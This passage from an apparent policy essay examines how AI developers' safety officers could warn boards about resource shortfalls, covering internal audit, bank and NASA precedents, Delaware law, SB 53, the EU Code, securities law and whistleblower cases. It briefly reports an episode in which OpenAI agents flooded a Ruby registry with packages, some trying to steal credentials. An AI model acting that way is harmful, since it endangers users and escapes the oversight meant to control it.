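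The accord also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard explains that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings would be a good place to agree on the missing provisions. A company could also add them on its own, because the four layers don't prevent a board committee from asking for staffing figures.

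### Someone to check the officer

An officer with a direct line to the board might still be wrong, or might exaggerate to get a bigger team. Schuett argues that developers need an internal audit function to tell the board how far it can trust what it hears. By this he means a team inside the company that doesn't answer to senior management and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, on whether the company's risk management works.

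His argument starts with part-time directors. They are responsible for overseeing risk, but they learn about it mostly from executives, who may say what they think the board wants to hear. Many companies respond by dividing the work into three "lines": the people who make the product manage its risks, specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors check both. For example, a chief risk officer might tell the board that a model poses little risk, and the head of internal audit might add that the method behind that conclusion is flawed.

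Schuett expects three benefits for AI developers. Auditors could find weak practices, such as failing to test for certain dangerous capabilities or following commitments only on paper. The board would get a more accurate picture. And employees who saw wrongdoing could approach someone independent of management without taking secrets outside the company.

Auditors could also check a resource warning, for instance by comparing the officer's estimates with the time recent evaluations took. This should make managers less likely to dismiss the warning as self-interested, and the officer less likely to exaggerate it.

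Schuett admits that audits have three limits. First, they slow development. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such delays worthwhile, partly because rushing can be expensive. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, senior managers can influence auditors informally, so he wants outside auditors as well. Third, the results depend on the auditors' skill, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

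A fourth problem, which his article lists among the practical difficulties, is that auditors need enough time and a company in a hurry may press them to rush. The people checking for a shortage could then be short of time themselves, so the audit team should also report on its own staffing to the board.

Schuett found no frontier developer with an internal audit function when he wrote. That may have changed, since Stelling and colleagues later gave five of the twelve developers a score above zero for involving internal audit in their frameworks. The accord's internal team could become the kind of audit function Schuett describes, provided it reports to the board committee and not to the managers whose controls it checks.

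### What happened at banks

There is little direct evidence on whether independent safety officers make AI developers safer, so people who want them often point to banks.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the share returns and profitability of American banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, including independent directors, mostly had no significant association with performance or were associated with worse performance.

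Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected, among other things, whether the risk officer was among the best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better returns and less exposure to rare, very large losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have less exposure to such losses the next year.

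Other studies are less encouraging. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found that setting up a board risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average (*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, 2021). They argue that a committee can still be useful because it helps a board take the risks it wants. Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it (*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, 2014). Putting an expert like Christiano on a committee may therefore not make a company more cautious, although his public statements suggest that he would try.

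The risk officer may not be the cause of the better results in the favourable studies, because a cautious bank is more likely both to give its risk officer a high rank and to refuse bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli used the previous year's score, but this only partly solves the problem, since a cautious bank tends to stay cautious for years.

The findings would be weak evidence about AI even if the officers did cause the results. The studies mostly measure a bank's own losses and returns, whereas the worst harm from an AI model might fall on people who have no connection with its developer. Bank risk officers also have long records of bad loans to draw on and the backing of bank supervisors, while AI safety officers have neither. There are also too few frontier developers for anyone to run a comparable study on them for a long time.

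### What happened at NASA

The *Columbia* disaster is a single case, but it shows more clearly than a correlation how a reporting line can matter. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the space shuttle's wing during launch. Engineers asked several times for images that might show the damage, but managers didn't obtain them. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam strike. The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget and many of the people who were supposed to question its safety. The report recommended an independent technical authority that would set technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund this authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or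 costs. The report also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

This is only one accident, and hindsight can make it too easy for investigators to identify a decisive mistake. NASA may still be a better comparison than banking, because a frontier developer also prepares a few complicated launches under schedule pressure. The investigators treated independent authority and independent funding as parts of the same remedy, but the White House Accord, as reported, does not.

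### Five powers

The officer needs enough rank to attend the meetings that set the budget and the release calendar. Beyond that, more rank may not help much, since even Ilya Sutskever couldn't get his team its chips. Specific powers would probably help more.

If the board appointed and removed the officer, a chief executive couldn't dismiss them over an unwelcome warning. Protection from dismissal wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI's July reorganisation shows that a company can put another manager above the head of safety without dismissing anyone. The board committee should therefore also have to approve any change to the officer's reporting line, pay or duties. An interim officer needs the same protection, because a company could easily replace one by saying it is still looking for a permanent head. The committee could still vote to remove a poor officer and record why.

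Private meetings let directors ask questions that the officer wouldn't answer freely in front of the chief executive. The company should schedule them in advance, perhaps every quarter. If the officer has to request a meeting, management will take the request as a sign that something is wrong, and an anxious officer may put off asking. Scheduled meetings would also make it clear that the officer has permission to talk to the directors, which could be disputed if the contact were informal. The main drawback is that they would take an hour or so of the directors' time.

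The officer needs access to budgets to calculate whether safety commitments exceed resources. That access should include the release calendar, the staff list, the compute allocations and the logs of what the chips were running. Companies can fairly object that release plans are sensitive and staff sometimes leak, but they can limit the full figures to the officer and one or two analysts. The officer should learn of any change to the release calendar on the same day as the head of research.

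A protected budget would stop managers from moving safety staff or chips to another project mid-quarter. But it protects only what the company allocated, so the invented department would still have been 2.5 million GPU-hours short. The protected amount can also become a ceiling, because managers can cite it to refuse further requests. And chips may sit idle while the safety team waits for a finished model. The committee could let other teams borrow them if those teams return the hours before the tests are due.

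Authority to stop a release is the hardest of the five to get right. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. An officer with a permanent veto could hold up a model worth billions of dollars over a disputed estimate, and few boards would agree to that. It might also produce fewer warnings, because if every warning automatically halted a release, an officer who was only 60% sure of a shortfall would have a strong reason to wait for better figures. A temporary hold seems more workable. The officer could delay a release that lacked the promised tests until the board committee met and decided whether to extend the hold.

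## What does the law already require the officer and the company to say?

A safety officer at a Delaware corporation already has a legal duty to report some bad news to superiors, even if the job description doesn't mention it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware company law applies to their officers wherever they work. But the leading cases are about contaminated ice cream and sexual harassment, and applying them to a shortage of testers takes some argument. The newer AI laws are more directly relevant, though they mostly concern what a company tells outsiders about its models.

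### Red flags in Delaware

Shareholders enforce Delaware's duty of oversight by suing on the company's behalf, usually after a scandal. The duty dates from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over improper payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings timely, accurate information to management and the board. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors can breach the duty by having no reporting system at all, or by consciously ignoring the one they have.

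*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that such a claim can get past the first stage. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products containing listeria. According to the shareholders, managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. A lawyer could argue that catastrophic risk is just as central to a frontier developer, and that a board which never hears whether its safety team can do its work lacks a proper reporting system.

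Until January 2023, Delaware's courts had expressly recognised oversight duties only for directors, as Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non Director Corporate Officers* explains. That month, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended them to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023). Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, for allowing a culture of sexual harassment to develop and for harassing employees himself. Fairhurst argued that officers had no duty of oversight, but Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster ruled that they did. Officers run the business full time, so they must deal with the red flags they see or report them upward. This duty is generally limited to their own area, but an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it even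 if it concerns another department.

A resource shortfall can count as a red flag, because the Delaware Court of Chancery defined the term broadly, as information that matters to the officer's duties or that a senior officer or the board would want. A board would presumably want to know that the tests it has promised the public have 82% of the staff they need.

Liability is much narrower. Shareholders must show that the officer knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously did nothing, and that the failure was sustained, systematic or striking enough to amount to bad faith. Carelessness isn't enough. An officer who honestly underestimates how long an evaluation takes is therefore not liable, but one who calculates the shortfall and still tells the board for three quarters that everything is fine might be.

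The word "misconduct" also matters, because OpenAI may have broken a public pledge without breaking any law if its Superalignment team received less compute than promised. Delaware's judges have been reluctant to treat poor management of a business risk as a breach of the duty of oversight. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered an enormous hack. A board committee was briefed on cybersecurity in February 2019, but the full board apparently heard nothing about the subject before the attack came to light in December 2020. The court criticized this but found neither bad faith nor a violation of law by the company.

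The McDonald's case ended without liability for anyone on the oversight claims. The court dismissed the claims against the directors on March 1, 2023, because the shareholders hadn't adequately alleged bad faith (JD Supra). Later that month Laster dismissed the oversight claims against Fairhurst too, on procedural grounds, as the law firm Duane Morris (2023) reported. Shareholders normally have to ask the board to bring such a suit, unless too many of the directors can't judge the request fairly. That exception didn't apply because the directors no longer faced liability themselves.

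So Delaware law requires the officer to speak, but it sets no deadline, form or fixed recipient. If Saachi Jain told Mia Glaese that OpenAI's safety teams were 92 person-weeks short, Jain would arguably have reported upward. Glaese would then have her own duty to report, as would Mark Chen and Sam Altman after her, but the law doesn't guarantee that the figure would reach a director.

### California turns the framework into a legal obligation

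California's main AI safety law makes it easier to say that a shortfall involves misconduct. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the framework promises a full round of tests before each release, an officer who finds in March that August's tests lack staff is forecasting a violation of state law, which is much closer to the kind of red flag Delaware's courts take seriously.

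The law lists ten things that a framework has to describe, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, and which "internal governance practices" ensure that all this happens. Resources aren't on the list, so the company could describe its governance at length without mentioning a budget. It also doesn't have to name a responsible officer.

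The law's reach also depends on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In an exchange reproduced by the newsletter writer Zvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls it weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. The Responsible Scaling Policy contains the promise that an officer will oversee resources. If the compliance framework doesn't repeat that promise, California probably can't penalise Anthropic just for breaking it.

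The ban on false statements is broader because it applies to any document. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. A company's announcement that it is "on track" to test its August model fully looks misleading if its own officer has just calculated that the staff can do only 69% of the work.

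The law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The California Assembly records that an amendment added this exception while the bill was before the legislature. A chief executive who has never seen the officer's figures could honestly say that the tests are on track, but would find that harder after receiving them. A written warning therefore has some legal effect even if the board ignores it, because it changes what the company can honestly claim afterwards.

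The penalties are small. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The invented safety department was 92 person-weeks and 2.5 million GPU-hours short. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and a GPU-hour costs $2, the missing staff time would cost about $900,000 and the missing compute $5 million. On those guesses, funding the plan would cost about $5.9 million, more than the maximum penalty for five violations. The penalty alone wouldn't persuade a finance director to fund the plan, though companies have other reasons to obey the law.

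A company can also deal with a shortfall by weakening its framework, but it must then publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. The justification must not be misleading, so a company that cut its testing because it was short of staff would take a risk by giving only scientific reasons.

When it releases a model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to report how many people ran the tests or for how long. Every three months or so, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. According to the amendments proposed alongside LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, this requirement is flawed because the company chooses which assessments to run, so it can limit what the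 state learns by assessing less thoroughly. An underfunded testing team would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it, because it would run fewer tests and have less to summarise.

### Who SB 53 protects

California law gives special protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. This covers a safety officer and most of the people who would supply the officer's figures. The company may not punish them for reporting a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague who can investigate it. The company's directors would presumably count as having authority over the officer.

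An employee is protected for a report only if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law. A report that the company missed a test its framework requires would qualify. A warning that it will miss the test in August unless it hires four people is more doubtful, since nothing has gone wrong yet and an understaffed test isn't in itself a specific danger. The officer's protection is therefore clearest after the test has been missed, when it is too late for new hires to help.

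An employee who does qualify need only show that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them even without the report. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The same employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating such a danger or violating the law. The company must update the person who made the report every month. At least once a quarter, it must also share all reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.

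This is the only regular channel to the board that SB 53 creates. A tester could use it to report that a schedule makes the promised evaluation impossible, and management couldn't keep the report from the directors indefinitely. But the report could still arrive too late, because one filed the day after a quarterly summary might wait three months, which is longer than some models spend in testing. And if nobody on the safety team reports the problem, the directors won't learn of it through this channel.

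### The EU's rule on resources

Europe's rules come closest to addressing this duty. The EU AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a set of commitments published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign.

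Commitment 8 of that chapter has three measures. Under the first, a signatory defines who is responsible for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board independent assurance about it. Under the second, the company's management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to those people, and the resources must be appropriate for the risks. The Code's list of resources includes compute but not calendar time. The third covers a healthy risk culture, including protection for workers who report systemic risks to the authorities.

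The second measure does cover a shortage of resources in itself. A signatory whose safety team lacks the compute for its evaluations may not be complying with the Code, even if no test has gone wrong and no model has harmed anyone. None of the American laws described here goes that far for AI developers.

But nobody has to report the shortage. Management must oversee the allocation, and a board could do that by approving one line in an annual budget. The Code sets no ratio of resources to commitments and doesn't require a signed statement that the resources are adequate. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, receives each signatory's framework, including a description of who is responsible for what. The office could ask how many staff and chips those responsible have, but it would need a reason to do so.

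For the first measure, the Code describes an arrangement that counts as compliance, in which the executive who supports and monitors risk management isn't also responsible for research or product development. OpenAI can't easily use this arrangement with Glaese in that role, since she runs both research and safety, but it can name a different executive or satisfy the measure in some other way.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and it isn't binding even on those who sign, as LawAI explains. But the Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. The underlying AI Act is binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

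The Act's own reporting duty concerns results, because it requires companies to report "serious incidents". The definition fits AI models poorly because its drafters had finished products in mind. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It didn't report an episode in May, when its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If companies can disagree about whether the May episode was a serious incident, they would also disagree about what counts as "insufficient resources", so a law that requires them to report a shortage should specify how to calculate it.

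### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended version largely follows California's law in requiring large developers to publish a framework and making them liable for false statements about it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations can each carry a penalty of up to $3 million. These rules apply to documents and incidents, so a company that describes its tests accurately and has had no incident can comply while giving its safety team almost no resources.

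The interesting part is who will supervise it. The Act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rule for those firms, as amended in 2023, already has several of the missing pieces:

- The firm must designate a chief information security officer.
- The officer reports in writing to the board at least once a year.
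- The board must confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources to the cybersecurity programme.
- The officer and the highest-ranking executive both sign a yearly certificate of compliance, or an acknowledgement that the firm fell short.

The certificate covers compliance with the whole rule, so it isn't quite an adequacy statement, and the rule doesn't define "sufficient". Nor does being an AI developer by itself bring a company under the rule. Still, the department has supervised firms under a rule like this for years, and legislators who wanted one for safety officers could copy most of the wording.

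Illinois SB 315 deals with audits, which could expose a shortage that a company's own reports leave out. How much they expose depends on the auditor's instructions. An auditor who compares completed tests with the framework will find a missed test months after it was due. One who also asks for the release calendar and the staff list can spot a shortage coming next quarter. If the company chooses and pays its auditors, they have an incentive not to ask too many questions. Rif Saurous, of METR, told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that they would be invited back, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

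### What investors are entitled to hear

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its safety promises also became subject to the securities law that governs public companies. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company have been subject to it for years. Part of that law, the ban on securities fraud, already applies to OpenAI because it also covers shares sold privately.

A company may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important, but it doesn't have to disclose everything material. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence can't support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. So a company can usually say nothing about its safety staffing. But if it tells investors that it tests every model thoroughly before release, it may also have to disclose that it can't test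 them all that thoroughly.

Warnings about risk can mislead as well. As a prediction, Anthropic's warning that it may lack the time to test new models is unusually frank. If the safety officer had already reported that the next model's tests wouldn't fit the schedule, "may" would be the wrong word. A federal appeals court allowed a case of this kind against Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2021. The company had found a privacy flaw in its Google+ network, and an internal memo had warned about the consequences of disclosing it, but the next quarterly reports told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. (The Supreme Court took up a similar question in a Facebook case in 2024 and then dismissed it without deciding.)

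Most resource shortfalls would fail the test of materiality. A shortfall of ninety-two person-weeks is trivial to an investor in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It becomes important if it could delay a flagship model or lead to an incident that drives away customers, which depends on what the missing people would have been testing. Securities law protects investors from losing money through bad information, so it mostly doesn't cover an underfunded test that endangers the public but not the share price.

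Listed companies must also have disclosure controls, which are procedures for getting information to the people who decide what investors need to know. Every quarter, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify that they have evaluated how well these controls work. The safety officer doesn't sign anything, but if the officer's warnings stop at a research vice president, the two executives could certify the accounts without knowing that a statement about testing was out of date. Many companies ask department heads to sign internal certificates to support the executives' certification. Adding the safety officer to that list would take little time, and the officer's certificate could state whether the company has the staff, compute and time to meet its safety commitments.

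The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to a supervisor. An officer who warns of a shortage of testers is probably covered if the warning adds that the annual report states otherwise and the officer reasonably believes this, but probably not if it mentions only the shortage. A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers larger remedies and sometimes a share of the penalty, but only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

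### SolarWinds

Security chiefs still discuss *SEC v. SolarWinds*, a case that involved a warning about resources. Hackers linked to Russia had inserted malicious code into the company's software, which thousands of customers then installed. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors about the company's cybersecurity before and after the attack.

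SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website that described strong passwords and careful access controls. The SEC compared this statement with internal documents. In 2018 an engineer had warned that the company's remote access setup was "not very secure". Brown himself had described critical assets as very vulnerable in presentations. In September 2020, three months before the attack became public, an internal document that reached Brown said that the security problems found in the past month had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve" them.

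That last sentence describes a resource shortfall in almost the sense used here. The SEC wanted to use it as evidence that the company and Brown had known more than they told investors.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's risk warnings, its disclosures after the attack, and its allegedly deficient disclosure controls. He also found some upbeat blog posts and press releases too vague to mislead anyone. He let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed against both the company and Brown, because the statement made specific factual claims that the internal documents seemed to contradict. The SEC dropped those remaining claims in November 2025, saying the decision was discretionary and didn't necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

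No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone, so the case sets a limited precedent. The 2024 ruling still helps show which public statements are risky. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to support a legal claim, but "We run our full set of biological tests on every model before release" is specific, and a memo showing that staff could complete only 69% of those tests would contradict it.

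If an internal memo warns that a frontier developer has not funded the safety tests it publicly promised, the developer can remove the contradiction by funding the tests or correcting its public statement. It can also try to stop officers from writing such memos, and how personal liability affects an officer's candour is a serious question. But under the SEC's theory, the warnings would not have hurt SolarWinds if the company had acted on them. The SEC objected to SolarWinds leaving its Security Statement on its website while the warnings accumulated.

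### Proposals in December 2026

California is the most active state. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, led to a report with recommendations on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Newsom had already signed two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors.

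CalMatters lists further recommendations. The state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who could then report a shortage with less fear for their contracts or settlements. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents. State officials might assign evaluations to auditors, which would weaken the pressure Saurous described.

One recommendation would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which comes very close to the question of safety resources. A company that can measure that can also measure how much compute its safety work uses, and publishing both figures would tell the public a good deal. The recommendations that CalMatters and the governor's office list don't include the safety figure, a named officer, or a certificate that safety resources are adequate.

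Independent testing at every stage would still make shortages harder to hide, because an outside evaluator would notice if no tests were finished. But the proposals aren't law. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them.

LawAI proposes amending SB 53 to require quarterly reports on each kind of catastrophic risk, with an update within 24 hours if a risk rises substantially. It also proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. I think this second requirement could do more to secure resources for safety work than its modest wording suggests, because if a company had only two people to watch 1,200 agents, a regulator could reasonably question whether that counts as a procedure.

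In Congress, much of the argument is about the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic. Zvi describes the draft as a variation on the Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and isn't sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Calvin objects that the draft would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model. Overriding state law matters to a safety officer because, if a federal law replaced SB 53's provisions on frameworks and false statements without an equivalent, a company that lacked the resources to meet its safety commitments would again be breaking only a promise. But Congress could settle the questions of state law and blocking powers without requiring anyone to certify a safety budget.

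The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would help an officer more directly. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it includes reports made inside the company. An officer whose managers ignored a warning that a dangerous model would go untested could plausibly rely on it without showing that anybody had broken a law. A general complaint about understaffing would be less likely to qualify. As introduced, the bill protects people who choose to speak, but it doesn't name a responsible officer or require a certificate. If Congress hasn't passed it by January 3, 2027, when the current term ends, it will have to be reintroduced.

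### Who must tell whom what

The table lists the duties in existing rules, with Illinois SB 315 and the main proposals at the end. It omits the voluntary White House Accord.

| Source | Who speaks | To whom | About what | Gap on resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company law | Officer | A superior or the board | Red flags in the officer's area | No deadline or fixed recipient; liability requires bad faith |
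| SB 53, publication | Company | The public | Its framework, changes to it, and test summaries at release | No figures for staff, compute or time |
| SB 53, reports to the state | Company | Office of Emergency Services | Incidents, and summaries of internal-use assessments | Fewer assessments mean less to report |
| SB 53, internal channel | Company | Officers and directors, quarterly | Anonymous reports and the company's responses | Empty unless an employee speaks first |
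| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Company | AI Office, through its framework | Who is responsible for systemic risk | Management must oversee resources, but nobody must report a shortage |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Company | The public and the state | Its framework; incidents within 72 hours | No duty to disclose or certify resources |
| Securities law | Company; chief executive and chief financial officer certify | Investors and the SEC | Material facts that keep its statements from misleading | Silence is usually lawful; the safety officer signs nothing |
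| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor | Depends on the terms of the audit | The company's safety practices | Finds a future shortage only if the auditor sees plans and budgets |
| California's November proposals | Company | The state | Compute used to automate AI development; incidents within 48 hours | No matching figure for safety compute |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Anyone who chooses to | A superior or the authorities | Violations and specific dangers | Protects a warning but doesn't require one |

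## Why might an officer stay silent, or a company promise less?

Most of these rules allow a safety officer to stay silent about a resource shortfall, and silence is usually easier than giving a warning. A company that does receive a warning has an easy way to close the gap, which is to promise less.

### What a warning can cost

AI companies pay senior staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments. If an officer joins with $8 million in shares vesting evenly over four years and the company dismisses them after 18 months, they keep $3 million and lose $5 million.

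Employees leaving OpenAI could once lose their vested equity too. In May 2024, Vox reported that they could lose all of it if they refused to sign an exit agreement or broke its terms (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred them for life from criticising OpenAI, and prohibited them from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Some employees had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo. Daniel Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so that the agreement wouldn't bind him, and Sam Altman confirmed his account (Fortune, 2024).

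Altman said that OpenAI had never clawed anything back, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Some of the documents Vox obtained reportedly carried his signature, which makes his claim harder to accept, though chief executives do sign papers they haven't read closely. Fortune (2025) reported that a year later Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Markov was by then at Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

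On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)). Quartz reported that the company also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from it, unless both sides had agreed not to disparage each other. That exception could matter for a safety officer, since senior people are more likely to negotiate individual terms. The promise not to cancel units also covers only vested ones, so the officer in the example would still lose $5 million.

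An officer who keeps the job can still lose influence. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized", and that staff who tried to publish research on the risks felt a chilling effect. He also warned of a less deliberate pressure, in which the majority view and everyone's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable opinion inside a company. An officer whose colleagues think 82% coverage is fine may come to agree, and so stay silent without feeling afraid.

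Employees in ordinary workplaces also withhold concerns. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker". The sample is small, but these employees did not need the threat of a multimillion-dollar loss to keep quiet.

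Employees who report more serious problems can face severe penalties. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% of the employees who had exposed fraud at large American companies under their own names reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. Reporting a shortfall of 92 person-weeks is much milder than reporting fraud, so an officer's risk is presumably lower.

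### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, is the best-known example of an AI researcher who took a concern to the board, though the most important point in his case is disputed. In 2023 he wrote a memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights or key algorithms. By his account on a podcast, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he showed the memo to a few colleagues and leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. The directors apparently pressed management about security. Management was unhappy, and human resources gave him a formal warning.

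OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He had shared a document about safety and security planning with three outside researchers for feedback. He says that this was normal at the time and that he had removed anything sensitive. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. Aschenbrenner also says that the company told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning, and that a lawyer had asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

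OpenAI's spokesperson said the concerns the researcher raised internally, including to the board, "did not lead to his separation" (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*). The company told Business Insider that it disagreed with many of his claims (reported by NDTV). Some former colleagues remember him as abrasive and politically clumsy, which is a third possible explanation for his departure.

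Outsiders can't settle this, because an employer that wants to remove someone for one reason can usually cite another, and an employee who was really dismissed for the other reason can still blame the first. Even with the dispute unsettled, a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Aschenbrenner is right will see writing a memo to the board as risky.

His account contains one encouraging detail. The memo worked, at least to the extent that directors started asking questions. But sending it seems to have been his own idea, so he had no more cover than Mikita Balesni had for his informal talks with directors. (The dismissal didn't ruin him. Two months later he launched a hedge fund that managed over $1.5 billion by October 2025, but few safety officers can count on that.)

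### Protection in 2026

OpenAI removed one threat by withdrawing the exit terms. New statutes partly remove another, but they leave gaps that an anxious officer would notice.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known in January 2026 to have trained a model large enough for California's SB 53 to apply. The list has probably grown since, but at the time an employee elsewhere couldn't have told from public information whether the law applied to them. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the protections aren't good enough as written, but that the state could improve them a good deal by how it interprets the law. The companies had argued for narrower protections. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which backed the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that they warned of economic and public relations harm from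 shielding insiders who might reveal proprietary information (*California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). He partly agreed, because he thought very wide protection would invite unfair use.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the pending federal bill could also fail to protect some evaluators contracted to test frontier models, and employees who report violations of state AI law.

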